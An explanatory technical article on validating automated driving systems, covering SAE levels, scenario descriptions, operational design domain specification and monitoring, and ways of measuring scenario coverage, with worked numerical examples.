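# From test results to performance claims within an automated vehicle's operational design domain

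## Driving systems, scenarios and kinds of performance claim

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that, while engaged, performs the whole task of driving a vehicle. Its manufacturer designs it for a stated set of conditions, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather, and has to show that it drives safely in them. Much of the evidence comes from tests in which engineers put the system into particular traffic situations and record what it does. Because they can run only a limited number of tests, any statement about how the system drives across all its permitted conditions is an inference from the situations they tested. People make several quite different statements from the same test records.

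### What the system does, and the SAE levels

The standard vocabulary comes from the engineering association SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016. It divides driving into steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It excludes choosing the destination. Six levels, from 0 to 5, describe how the human driver and the system share these tasks. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver still does some of the driving and supervises the rest. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance to the car ahead, is a Level 1 feature. The term automated driving system (ADS) applies only to Levels 3 to 5.

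At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within its design conditions, while a person stays ready to take over on request. A typical example is a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams and hands control back when the jam clears. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over, because it brings the vehicle to a stable stop by itself when it fails or reaches the edge of its conditions. Driverless taxis that serve one part of a city are Level 4 systems. A Level 5 system is not limited to certain places, weather or times of day, and can drive in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage.

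*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that J3016 describes its levels as "nominal rather than ordinal", though many people read them as grades of driving skill. A level records how the designers divided the work between human and machine, so it doesn't indicate how often a system crashes. Level 4 shuttles, for example, have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades, a much easier job than a Level 3 system faces on open roads in bad weather.

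The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, including road types, weather, light and places. Manufacturers set these limits for systems at Levels 3 and 4.

An operational design domain (ODD) specifies where a system may drive, but not what the system must demonstrably do there. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) starts from this gap. The gap matters more for an automated driving system (ADS) than for driver assistance, where a supervising human is supposed to catch whatever the system misses. Under the UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, only an ADS lets the driver disengage from driving, because it has to manage every situation that can reasonably be expected within its ODD. A manufacturer that sells an ADS is therefore committed to a claim about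 the whole ODD, whatever the tests included.

### One cut-in at four levels of description

Test engineers describe traffic in scenes and scenarios. In the usual definitions, summarised in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026), a scene is a static snapshot of the surroundings and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. The full definition of a scene includes the road, the moving objects, each participant's information about itself, and the relations among all of these.

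In a cut-in, another car moves from the neighbouring lane into the space in front of the ADS vehicle. Safety experts need this scenario described in a sentence they can discuss, while a simulator needs numbers. To meet both needs, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed functional, logical and concrete levels of description. Later authors added an abstract level between the functional and logical levels.

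The functional description is in ordinary words: the ADS vehicle is driving in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, and a slower car in the left lane moves over in front of it. Experts use descriptions like this early on, when they list hazards.

The abstract description turns the sentence into constraints that a computer can check. In a cut-in, the other car starts in the adjacent lane and is later in the ADS vehicle's lane, directly ahead. Any stretch of traffic that satisfies these constraints is a cut-in, whatever the speeds. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) defines an abstract scenario as a set of concrete scenarios specified in temporal logic, a formal language for statements that use terms such as "eventually" and "until".

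At the logical level, the cut-in is described by parameters with ranges. For example, the ADS vehicle might travel at 40 to 60 km/h and the other car at 20 to 60 km/h, with a gap of 5 to 40 metres between them at the moment of crossing and a lane change lasting 2 to 6 seconds. Engineers can attach a probability distribution to each range. They can also add conditions. In this example, the other car must be slower than the ADS vehicle.

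The concrete description has a single value for each parameter: 60 km/h, 40 km/h, 15 metres, 3 seconds. It is the only form that testers can run. According to Menzel and colleagues, it becomes a test case only once the tester adds the expected behaviour. This might be that the vehicles don't touch, and that the ADS vehicle keeps a proper following distance once it has slowed to match the other car. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets the minimum following distance at 15.6 metres for a speed of 40 km/h, according to the copy on Lexploria.

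In the formal notation of Neurohr and colleagues, a concrete scenario is a function *C*: *T* → *S* that assigns a scene from the set *S* to every moment in the time span *T*. A logical scenario is a function from a parameter space *X* to concrete scenarios, so each choice of speeds, gap and duration yields one concrete scenario. The notation exposes an ambiguity in the word "concrete". The complete course of events, including every trajectory, exists only after the test has run, because it includes the ADS's own reaction. The tester specifies only the starting situation beforehand, and how the other participants behave from there depends on the laboratory's models. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) calls the complete course of events a "trajectory-level" concrete scenario and the starting situation an "attribute-level" one. Two laboratories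 can therefore run the same attribute-level concrete cut-in and see different events if the other car's simulated driver brakes in one laboratory but not in the other.

Neurohr and colleagues found that abstract and logical descriptions can probably express the same things for practical purposes, but that they suit different jobs. Logical descriptions use parameter ranges, which make it easy to generate thousands of tests within seconds. Abstract descriptions use constraints, which are better for finding the stretches of recorded traffic that contain a cut-in. This has to be done before anyone can count how often cut-ins happen.

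A scenario type is a class of traffic situations, such as cut-ins. The literature also calls it a scenario class or category, and *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes it as a qualitative description that groups similar quantitative scenarios. That definition doesn't specify how broad a class should be. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* treats both "Heavy Rain" and "Left Turn at an Unsignalized Intersection" as classes. A failure rate "in cut-ins" therefore means little without a written definition of which events count as cut-ins.

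### Four claims that people make from tests

A performance claim states how an ADS behaves in a stated domain, with a measure, a threshold and a degree of confidence. Here are four, all with invented numbers:

- The ADS passed this test: it was travelling at 60 km/h when a car at 40 km/h cut in 15 metres ahead, and it braked without contact.
- The ADS fails in one cut-in in 10,000.
- The ADS fails in one scenario in 100,000 across its ODD.
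- In cut-ins, the ADS avoids every collision that a competent and careful human driver would avoid.

To claim that an ADS passed a test, the tester needs a record of the run and a criterion for passing. The claim is then well supported, but it covers only that run. Suppose the ADS begins to brake one second after the cut-in and the other car holds its speed. With a gap of 15 metres, the ADS vehicle has to slow at about 1.6 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. With 8 metres, it needs about 6.3 m/s², which is emergency braking. With 6 metres, it needs about 35 m/s², which is beyond the brakes of any road car. All three gaps lie inside the logical scenario above, but a pass at 15 metres does not show whether the ADS would pass at 8 or 6 metres.

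A failure rate for the scenario type also requires a population of cut-ins and a rule for drawing tests from it. If the tester draws gaps evenly between 5 and 40 metres, while real drivers mostly leave 25 metres or more, the share of tests that end in failure will greatly overestimate the failure rate on the road. The tester needs enough runs to put a confidence level on the figure, and a definition of "failure". *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any event the assessor cares about, such as a crash, a near miss or a human taking over.

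Estimating a failure rate across the ODD requires knowing all the scenario types that occur there and how often the vehicle meets each of them. If cut-ins make up 2 per cent of all scenarios and the ADS fails in one in 10,000 of them, they contribute two failures per million scenarios. The domain-wide claim of one in 100,000 allows ten per million, so it holds only if all other scenario types, including any that nobody thought to list, together contribute no more than eight. Zhao and colleagues observe that most statistical work on failure rates covers particular scenario types and does not attempt to estimate a rate for the whole domain.

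The comparison with a human needs a reference driver, a model of a competent human whose response serves as the standard, and this model must face the same scenarios as the ADS. The comparison fits awkwardly at the end of the list because a developer can make it without a failure rate, by checking in each test whether the human model would have crashed. But the model must be sound. UN Regulation 157 contains two models, both meant to represent a "competent and careful" driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* reports simulations of both models in 38 real near-crashes after cut-ins, in which human drivers had avoided a collision. One model generally braked later than the humans had and crashed in three cases, while the other tended to brake substantially earlier. An ADS that matched the later-braking model would satisfy the comparison while driving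 worse than the people in the recordings.

This matters because regulators have settled on comparison with a human driver as their standard. UN News (2026) reports that new UN rules for ADS require driving that matches or exceeds that of a competent human. The rules are still in draft. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the text arrived on 28 July 2026 and counts as adopted unless objections come within six months. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, on the regulatory site GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers explain how they determine what such a driver would do, and would not presume any single approach to be better.

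### Risk in one scenario and risk on average

Microscopic risk is the risk that a system poses in a single scene or scenario, and macroscopic risk is the average risk that it imposes on society, for instance the rate of fatal accidents. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) use the terms this way in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* and hold that a safety assessment has to consider both.

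Microscopic risk can differ widely from the average. Suppose an ADS fails half the time when it meets an overturned lorry across its lane, a situation that makes up, say, one scenario in 100 million. The microscopic risk is high, but the cut-in failures from the example above contribute 400 times as much to the average. Software engineers have long known this pattern. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, who found that more than 60 per cent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a great many of these faults can leave the average almost unchanged.

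Scenario tests provide direct evidence about microscopic risk. Residual risk, the risk that remains after safety measures and testing, is harder to evaluate because doing so requires quantifying macroscopic risk. Betschinske and colleagues found that engineers have traditionally relied on long drives in real traffic for this.

### Three places to test, and the central problem

Tests take place in simulation, on a test track or on public roads. A simulator uses software to generate the other car, the road and often the sensor signals, so testers can repeat a dangerous cut-in safely. Track tests use a real vehicle on a real road surface, with staged traffic. Tests on public roads involve real traffic and people who have not agreed to take part.

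How testers choose scenarios is separate from where they run them. They can stage a chosen cut-in in any of the three settings, and they can also simulate thousands of miles of ordinary traffic. Zhao and colleagues treat driven miles as a random sequence of concrete scenarios drawn from the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the scenarios a vehicle meets in use within its ODD. In scenario-based testing, testers instead pick the cases, usually because they look difficult. Developers prefer scenario-based testing because proving safety by distance alone would take millions or billions of miles.

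When a team chooses which scenarios to test, the results no longer describe traffic. The four parameters of the cut-in vary continuously, so the logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, and a finite set of tests covers only a few of them. A regular grid does not solve this problem. Ten parameters with ten values each make ten billion combinations, and *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites a demonstration by Mori and colleagues that a grid can miss scenarios more critical than any it includes. Coverage measures record how much of the space the tests reached, but Zhao and colleagues argue that even 100 per cent coverage leaves the residual risk unknown. If a team runs 10,000 cut-ins of its own choosing and sees 50 failures, it learns some conditions in which its system fails. How often the system will fail on the road depends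 on how often other drivers produce those conditions, which the team has to find out from traffic data.

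## How an operational design domain is specified

Before a team can collect that data, it has to decide which roads, weather and traffic to include, and it records that decision in the ODD. In J3016, SAE International defines the ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the "requisite presence or absence" of certain traffic or road characteristics.

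An ODD belongs to a feature, so one car can have several. If a car has a Level 3 feature for motorway jams and a Level 4 feature for parking, tests of the parking feature are no evidence about the motorway one. An ODD is a statement of intent because it describes the conditions in which a feature is "designed to function". A manufacturer that specifies "rain up to 2.5 mm/h" still has to show that its system drives safely in such rain. The list of conditions is open-ended ("including, but not limited to"), so manufacturers choose which to mention. An ODD can require some conditions, such as clear lane markings, and exclude others, such as roadworks. One of J3016's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

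### A common list of conditions

ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sets out a common taxonomy that makes ODDs from different manufacturers easier to compare. The taxonomy has three branches. Scenery is whatever stays in place: the drivable area with its lanes, edges and surface, junctions, special structures, and temporary features of the road. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery even though they change. Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, light, and the vehicle's data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the ADS vehicle itself.

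The British Standards Institution (BSI) specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), had already used these branches and attached units to many of the entries. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), PAS 1883 informed ISO 34503 and has since become a guide to applying it.

Khastgir offers two ways to write down the limits, as a checklist or as sentences. The checklist has a row for each attribute, with "yes", "no" or a number beside it. It is easy to fill in but has no good place for a limit that depends on another condition. Sentences can express such a limit. Khastgir's template uses "we allow" and "we do not allow", followed by exceptions. One example allows motorways except in rain. Another sets the maximum speed at 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain.

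A manufacturer that includes a broad category in an operational design domain also includes every subcategory. Khastgir divides motorways into those with and without active traffic management, so a manufacturer that allows "motorways" has accepted both kinds, including those where the speed limit changes with the traffic.

### What a machine-readable ODD adds

ASAM, an association that publishes standards for vehicle development and testing, released version 1.0.0 of its OpenODD format in April 2025. According to ASAM (2025), engineers can write an ODD in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), a spreadsheet, or a language they also use for scenarios, and can convert one form into another. Software can then check whether a test scenario or recorded drive falls inside the ODD.

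OpenODD also requires whoever writes an ODD to decide how to treat conditions it doesn't mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the two modes: restrictive, which excludes anything unlisted, and permissive, which includes it. For example, if an ODD has no entry for hail, the ADS should not drive in hail under restrictive mode, but under permissive mode the manufacturer is claiming that it can.

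*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that turns a YAML description of an ODD into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true. If no such values exist, the ODD contradicts itself. The tool can also check whether the current situation fits the ODD. In the paper's example, a parking system accepts spaces longer than 12 metres on a curve, but excludes those with puddles or snow if they are on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane. The solver correctly rejects a 13-metre space on a snowy shoulder. But because the exclusion joins surface and location with "and", the same rules would accept snow in any other location. Checking for contradictions does not show whether the engineers meant to allow that.

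A format also cannot supply a condition that nobody thought of. ASAM accepts in an earlier concept paper for OpenODD that no list of attributes can be exhaustive. An ODD can be complete only relative to its list, meaning that its author has defined a sharp boundary for every attribute on it.

### A motorway ODD with numbers

Here is a short ODD for an imaginary Level 3 motorway system. The limits describe no real product.

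| Attribute | Limit |
|---|---|
| Road | Motorway with a barrier between the two directions and at least two lanes each way, each at least 3.5 m wide |
| Bends | Radius of 500 m or more |
| Structures | No tunnels, toll plazas or roadworks |
| Lane markings | Visible on both sides of the lane, with no gap longer than 3 seconds of driving |
| Rain | Up to 2.5 mm/h, as a one-minute average at the vehicle |
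| Snow and surface | No snowfall, no snow or ice on the road, standing water no deeper than 2 mm |
| Wind | Ten-minute average up to 13.8 m/s, gusts up to 20 m/s |
| Visibility | Meteorological optical range of at least 500 m |
| Light | Daylight above 2,000 lux |
| Other road users | Cars, vans, lorries, buses and motorcycles, moving or stationary |
| Speed of the ADS vehicle | Up to 110 km/h in dry weather, up to 80 km/h in any rain |
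| Anything not listed | Excluded |

Meteorological optical range is the distance over which a beam from a standard lamp fades to 5 per cent of its strength. Unlike "good visibility", it can be measured with instruments, and two people who measure it will get roughly the same answer.

Suppose the manufacturer had written "light rain" in the rain entry instead. Khastgir suggests that light rain is anything below 2.5 mm/h, but also requires authors to state the time and area over which they measure, because rainfall varies within seconds and over tens of metres. If 2 mm of rain falls in a ten-minute shower and the rest of the hour is dry, the average is 2 mm/h over the hour, which is light rain, but 12 mm/h over the ten minutes, which is heavy rain on Khastgir's scale.

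If the ADS crashes in that shower, the manufacturer can argue that the rain was heavy and the crash happened outside the ODD, while a critic can argue that the rain was light, and both will have measured correctly. For the same reason, it is unclear whether a hundred failure-free runs under sprinklers at 2 mm/h are evidence about the shower. A claim such as "fewer than one failure in 100,000 scenarios in light rain" is then untestable, because nobody can decide which failures and scenarios to count.

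Even the specification has lapses of this kind. Khastgir's checklist for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park allows snow and standing water in "small depths only". Another of the examples allows bends with a radius of curvature below 1/500 m, which is two millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a curvature of at most 1/500 per metre, or a radius of at least 500 metres. A human reader can guess that, but software that applied the limit as written would reject every road bend.

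### The conditions where the vehicle will drive

Suppose the imaginary system goes on sale to commuters whose motorway has a two-kilometre tunnel and regular autumn fog. The tunnel and the fog are outside the ODD but belong to the target operational domain, meaning the real conditions where people will use the vehicle. ISO treats an ODD as a specification of an ADS, and a target operational domain as a description of an environment in which various systems may have to work.

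ISO is less clear about whether the target operational domain or the ODD should be larger. It says the target operational domain is often wider, but also expects the ODD of any ADS operating there to include all of it. Both are probably right, the first as a description of real deployments and the second as something a buyer should ask for. Where the ODD doesn't cover the whole target operational domain, ISO requires measures to deal with the difference, such as a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe stop.

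Someone therefore has to compare the two descriptions before deployment, and ISO assigns this task to the developer. A city council can help by writing down the conditions of its streets when it buys a driverless service. Road authorities often lack a description of what the systems can handle. CEDR, the association of European national road authorities, reports that they regularly overestimate or underestimate the systems' capabilities because manufacturers publish so little.

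A well-supported claim about the whole ODD gives the commuters no evidence about the tunnel. It may also rest partly on tests in conditions that never occur on their motorway.

### How a system notices that it is leaving

While it drives, an ADS has to compare the conditions around it with its ODD. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines this monitoring as checking whether the current conditions, as measured by the vehicle's sensors, satisfy the ODD specification. Few cars carry a calibrated rain gauge, so the imaginary system would have to infer the rainfall rate from something else, perhaps drops on the windscreen, to apply its 2.5 mm/h limit. The same paper notes that methods of measuring these conditions remain largely unstandardised, and ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring, so a vehicle may apply a precisely specified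 limit only approximately.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that an ODD's limits do not always match those of the data used to train the system's learned components. A camera network trained mostly on summer footage could struggle with low winter sun on a wet road, even though every entry in the table above is marked "permitted".

Some departures from the ODD are too short to matter. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 feature that needs visible lane lines and reaches a stretch where they have faded. The feature can manage briefly with a digital map or by following the car ahead, but it prompts the human to take over if the lines are missing for longer. According to J3016, the ADS determines when a change calls for this prompt, so the limit of an ODD often includes a duration as well as a condition. The three-second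 limit on lane markings in the table is an attempt to specify such a duration.

It is better to predict that a vehicle will leave its operational design domain than to detect the exit as it happens. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes forecasting the monitored conditions over the next few moments. Simple physics can predict whether the vehicle will still be on a permitted road, while less regular conditions need a statistical model. The system then issues a warning when the probability of leaving the domain passes one threshold and a critical alert when it passes a higher one. Information from outside the vehicle can extend the forecast. The NDS Association, an industry body for map data, describes how a server can approve a stretch of road, after which the vehicle checks conditions with its own sensors before enabling the function.

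The range of permitted conditions can also narrow during a trip. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes a proposal by Colwell and colleagues for a "restricted operational domain", which software recalculates from the system's health. If a radar fails, for instance, the vehicle might have to avoid fog even though its original ODD allows it.

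### Arguing that it will not leave unnoticed

A safety argument that covers only the ODD is worth little if the vehicle can wander out of it. In *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020) put forward four strategies for preventing this. Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the Swedish research project behind the paper, summarises them. Each suits a different sort of condition, and the motorway ODD needs all four:

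- **Build the limit into the feature.** The ADS controls its own speed, so software can hold it to 110 km/h. Nothing outside the vehicle has to trigger a response.
- **Check before accepting the trip.** The system can compare the expected arrival time with sunset and refuse to start if the journey would end in the dark. The argument then depends on the estimate, and a long traffic jam can spoil it.
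- **Define the limit in advance.** Tunnels and toll plazas stay where they are, so engineers can mark them on a map and have the ADS hand over before it reaches them. This works as long as the map is up to date.
- **Measure while driving.** Rain, fog and wind require sensors, and the argument has to show that they detect the change early enough.

An ADS may have to recognise that it is about to leave its operational design domain hundreds of metres in advance. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 110 km/h on a dry day and approaches roadworks that are missing from its map. If it gives the human ten seconds to take over, it covers about 305 metres in that time. If nobody responds and it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it needs another 235 metres to stop. The ADS would therefore have to recognise the roadworks about 540 metres ahead to be certain of stopping before them. With less warning, it must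 brake harder, shorten the handover or drive for a while in conditions it was not designed for.

Warg's report identifies three hazards in the handover: the human and the ADS may disagree about who is driving, either may have to take control unprepared, or the transfer may take so long that it impairs the driving. In the project's example of a motorway lorry, the ADS slows to a standstill in its lane if the human does not take over. This stop is meant as a minimal risk condition, a stable state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) treats such conditions as a means of remaining inside the ODD. It argues for a hierarchy of them, because a vehicle with failing parts may not be able to reach the best one. Stopping on a motorway is still dangerous,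 so a claim about the ADS should count what happens during these stops.

None of the four strategies deals with a person who climbs out of a broken-down car. The table lists only vehicles as other road users, so a pedestrian puts the ADS outside its ODD just when it needs to brake. Designers of motorway systems know that people occasionally walk on motorways, so the manufacturer should not dismiss such a collision as "outside the ODD". Excluding a condition is justified only if the vehicle can recognise it and avoid it in time. The vehicle cannot do this for pedestrians on the carriageway, so this ODD should include them, and testing should cover them. ISO in any case recommends testing outside the ODD boundary as well as within it.

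### What the specification omits

The table allows rain up to 2.5 mm/h but doesn't specify how often it rains. This is normal, because an ODD defines which conditions may occur, and their frequency is part of the operational profile. ASAM's concept paper lists finding the exposure to a scenario within a given ODD as a separate task for data scientists, who need it to weight the test results.

The table also sets separate limits for most conditions. Rain at 2.4 mm/h, a 13 m/s crosswind, a visibility of 510 metres and a bend with a 500-metre radius are each within limits, so the ODD allows them all together. Khastgir advises developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with strong wind, and the manufacturer can add exceptions, as the table does for speed in rain. Without such exceptions, a claim about the whole ODD covers every combination that can occur, including those nobody has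 tested.

The behaviour of other road users is mostly missing from the ODD too. The ODD includes motorcycles and cars, but it doesn't specify whether the motorcycles ride between lanes or how closely the cars cut in. In ISO's scheme, engineers add this information when they write scenarios, which combine part of the ODD with events and the actions of other road users. For the ADS itself, Shinde and colleagues list 21 behaviours that a system should be able to demonstrate. One is a lane change, which they would specify with its conditions and success criteria, such as rain, a speed of 105 km/h and a target gap of two seconds.

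### Two cities with the same ODD

Because of these omissions, the motorways around two cities can fit the same ODD and still expose the same vehicle to very different risks. Suppose an ADS fails in one in 100,000 cut-ins in dry weather and one in 10,000 in permitted rain. Around city A, it meets two cut-ins an hour and drives in rain 5 per cent of the time. In a million hours of driving, it would fail in 19 of 1.9 million dry cut-ins and 10 of 100,000 wet ones, a total of 29 failures.

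Around city B, drivers cut in six times an hour and it rains for 20 per cent of the driving time. A million hours of driving there include 4.8 million dry cut-ins, with 48 failures, and 1.2 million wet ones, with 120 failures. The total of 168 failures is nearly six times city A's, with the same software and the same ODD. The real difference could be larger, because this calculation assumes that drivers in both cities leave the same gaps. If drivers in city B leave smaller gaps, each cut-in is more likely to result in a failure. A manufacturer that has measured its failure rate in city A therefore can't assume the same rate in city B just because both cities satisfy the specification.

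### Narrowing the domain

One answer is to drop rain from the ODD. Under the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, developers who cannot show sufficient safety within the conditions they have defined may need to restrict those conditions further. The narrower claim is easier to support because it requires fewer kinds of test and leaves out the conditions in which the system is weakest. Developers can widen the ODD again later. Khastgir expects them to start with a small ODD and add conditions as development continues.

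In city B, excluding rain from the ODD would remove 120 of the 168 failures, but it would also make the system unavailable for a fifth of the driving time and require a handover at every shower. If this adds 100,000 handovers per million hours of motorway travel, the change prevents more failures than it causes only if fewer than about one in 830 of those handovers goes wrong. An ODD limit set close to everyday weather adds especially many handovers because the vehicle crosses it often.

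Human drivers have to cover the 200,000 wet hours themselves, and they also have crashes. The narrower ODD improves the ADS's failure rate whether or not it makes the commuters safer. To find out whether commuters are safer, the manufacturer would have to count failed handovers and crashes in the rain as well as failures inside the ODD.

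## How scenario coverage is measured

A manufacturer will want to report what percentage of its ODD its tests cover. This percentage has a numerator (the items the team observed or tested), a denominator (all the items it could have observed or tested) and a rule for when an item counts as covered. The rule might require one test per item or a hundred, and might accept every completed test or only those the ADS passed. Distance driven is not a coverage measure because it has no upper limit to divide by.

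The choice of denominator can greatly change the coverage result. Schallau and Naujokat (2022), in *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing*, ran 100 five-minute simulations of city traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, each with 200 automated cars and 30 pedestrians. They treated every car in turn as the vehicle under test and cut its drive into segments, one for each road, which gave 113,767 segments. They then sorted the same segments into six different sets of classes and, for each set, divided the number of classes observed by the number possible.

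| What the classes describe | Classes observed | Classes possible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road network, signs and signals | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Weather, traffic density and time of day | 41 | 42 | 98% |
| Situations relevant to pedestrians | 76 | 84 | 90% |
| Other road users | 70 | 96 | 73% |
| Road network and other road users together | 175 | 360 | 49% |
| Everything together | 1,338 | 5,040 | 27% |

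All 11 road classes had appeared after 12,233 segments, so the remaining 100,000 segments did not increase coverage of those classes. Some of the 5,040 combinations cannot occur, and the percentage does not show how many of the 3,702 missing classes are impossible and how many are merely rare. Schallau and Naujokat also list pairs of features that never appeared together, to make the gaps easier to understand.

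*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes coverage of an ODD from coverage of recorded driving. A team measures the first by checking whether its collected scenarios include everything relevant in the ODD, and the second by checking whether they account for everything relevant in the recordings. Engineers also measure how much of the parameter space of a single logical scenario, such as a cut-in, their tests have reached. A team can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

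### Counting tags from the ODD

To measure coverage of an ODD, de Gelder and colleagues attach tags to scenarios. A tag is a label such as "truck" or "rain", and a scenario can have several. Let *L* be the set of tags, *C* the set of scenario types, and *N*(*l*, *c*) the number of recorded scenarios of type *c* with tag *l*. The team also chooses *n*, the number of examples it wants for each combination of tag and type. Coverage is then

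Coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*(*l*, *c*)) / (*n* × |*L*| × |*C*|),

where the sum runs over all combinations and |*L*| and |*C*| are the numbers of tags and types. The minimum prevents a surplus in one combination from making up for a shortage in another.

They tried this on HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. Treating each vehicle in turn as the ADS vehicle gave 109,986 records, in which software found more than 237,000 scenarios of ten types. Here are four of their counts:

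| Tag | Another car cuts in ahead | The vehicle merges between two others |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle alongside on the left | 161 | 17 |
| A vehicle changing lane to the left | 2,090 | 13 |

Coverage of the same recordings falls as *n* rises. With *n* = 10, every combination in this small table contributes its full 10, so coverage is 40/40, or 100 per cent. With *n* = 100, the contributions are 100, 17, 100 and 13, so coverage is 230/400, or 57.5 per cent. With *n* = 1,000, coverage is 1,191/4,000, or about 30 per cent.

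The full experiment paired 18 tags with the ten types, which gave 180 combinations. Coverage was 100 per cent for *n* = 10 and would have stayed there up to *n* = 12, the lowest count in the table. All 18 tags describe the kind, position, relative speed and manoeuvres of nearby vehicles, and none describes weather, light or the road. With these tags, the maker of the imaginary motorway system from the last section could report 100 per cent coverage without a single recording in rain. De Gelder and colleagues intend developers to take the tags from their own ODD.

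The formula counts each tag separately, even when every ODD attribute has a tag. Ten cut-ins in rain on straight roads and ten dry cut-ins on bends would satisfy both "rain" and "bend" for *n* = 10, although the data contain no cut-in on a wet bend. Full coverage may also be unattainable for harmless reasons, for example because cars rarely cut in on a single-lane road.

The same idea can apply to training data. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes counting the instances of each kind of road context in the data used to train a route planner.

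### Accounting for every moment and every vehicle

For coverage of recorded driving, de Gelder and colleagues begin with time. Let *T* be the set of all recorded moments and *M*(*t*) the number of scenarios in progress at moment *t*. Scenarios can overlap, for instance when the car ahead brakes while another car overtakes. The formula is

Time coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *M*(*t*)) / (*n* × |*T*|).

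Suppose a 100-second drive has one scenario in progress for 60 seconds, two at once for 15 seconds and none for 25 seconds. Time coverage is 75 per cent for *n* = 1 and 45 per cent for *n* = 2.

In HighD, the ten scenario types accounted for about 75 per cent of all moments. In the rest, either no other vehicle was doing anything the ten types describe, or no other vehicle was present. De Gelder and colleagues found that adding an eleventh type, driving with no leading vehicle, would raise time coverage to 100 per cent.

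That jump of 25 percentage points required no new recordings. Time coverage measures how well a list of types fits the data, and adding a broad enough type will always bring it to 100 per cent. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two types, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would be enough. The eleventh type does show that the missing quarter was driving with no vehicle ahead in the lane, probably the easiest part of motorway driving. But a stretch with a lost tyre in the lane would also fit "no leading vehicle", so 100 per cent time coverage does not show that the list includes every type that matters.

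Actor coverage is harder to inflate in this way. It is the share of relevant road users that take part in at least one scenario:

Actor coverage = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A*|,

where *A* is the set of relevant road users and *B* the set of those in scenarios. In the HighD experiment, *A* contained every vehicle that came within an imaginary box around the ADS vehicle, and *B* contained only the vehicles essential to a scenario, such as the car that cuts in.

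When the box covered only the vehicle's own lane up to 10 metres ahead, coverage was 100 per cent. It was lower at 15 metres because, in dense traffic, the box also included the car in front of the leading car. Coverage fell substantially when the box extended to neighbouring lanes or behind the vehicle. None of the ten types gave an essential role to a vehicle two lanes away, though such a vehicle may be about to move over. The low figures therefore showed which traffic the list of types neglected.

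A stricter version also considers how long each road user takes part. If a car is inside the box for 20 seconds and in a scenario for 5 of them, it counts fully towards actor coverage but only as 25 per cent here. The formula takes this share for each road user and averages the results:

Actor-over-time coverage = (1/|*A*|) × Σ (time of *a* in the box and in a scenario / time of *a* in the box).

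Both the time and actor measures depend on software that detects scenarios correctly. False detections raise the percentage, and missed scenarios lower it.

### Dividing parameters into cells

A cut-in 6 metres ahead and one 38 metres ahead can have the same tags. To distinguish them, engineers divide each parameter's range into bins and count the combinations of bins, called cells, that contain at least one test. The total number of cells is the product of the parameters' bin counts. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two parameters that have three values each and two that have two each, which make 3² × 2² = 36 combinations, 34 of them valid.

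Dividing the cut-in from the first section into steps of 5 km/h, 5 metres and 1 second gives four bins for the ADS vehicle's speed, eight for the other car's speed, seven for the gap and four for the duration of the lane change, or 4 × 8 × 7 × 4 = 896 cells. The other car has to be slower than the ADS vehicle, which rules out 168 cells and leaves 728. A team that tested all 728 but forgot to remove the impossible cells from the total would report 81 per cent coverage instead of 100.

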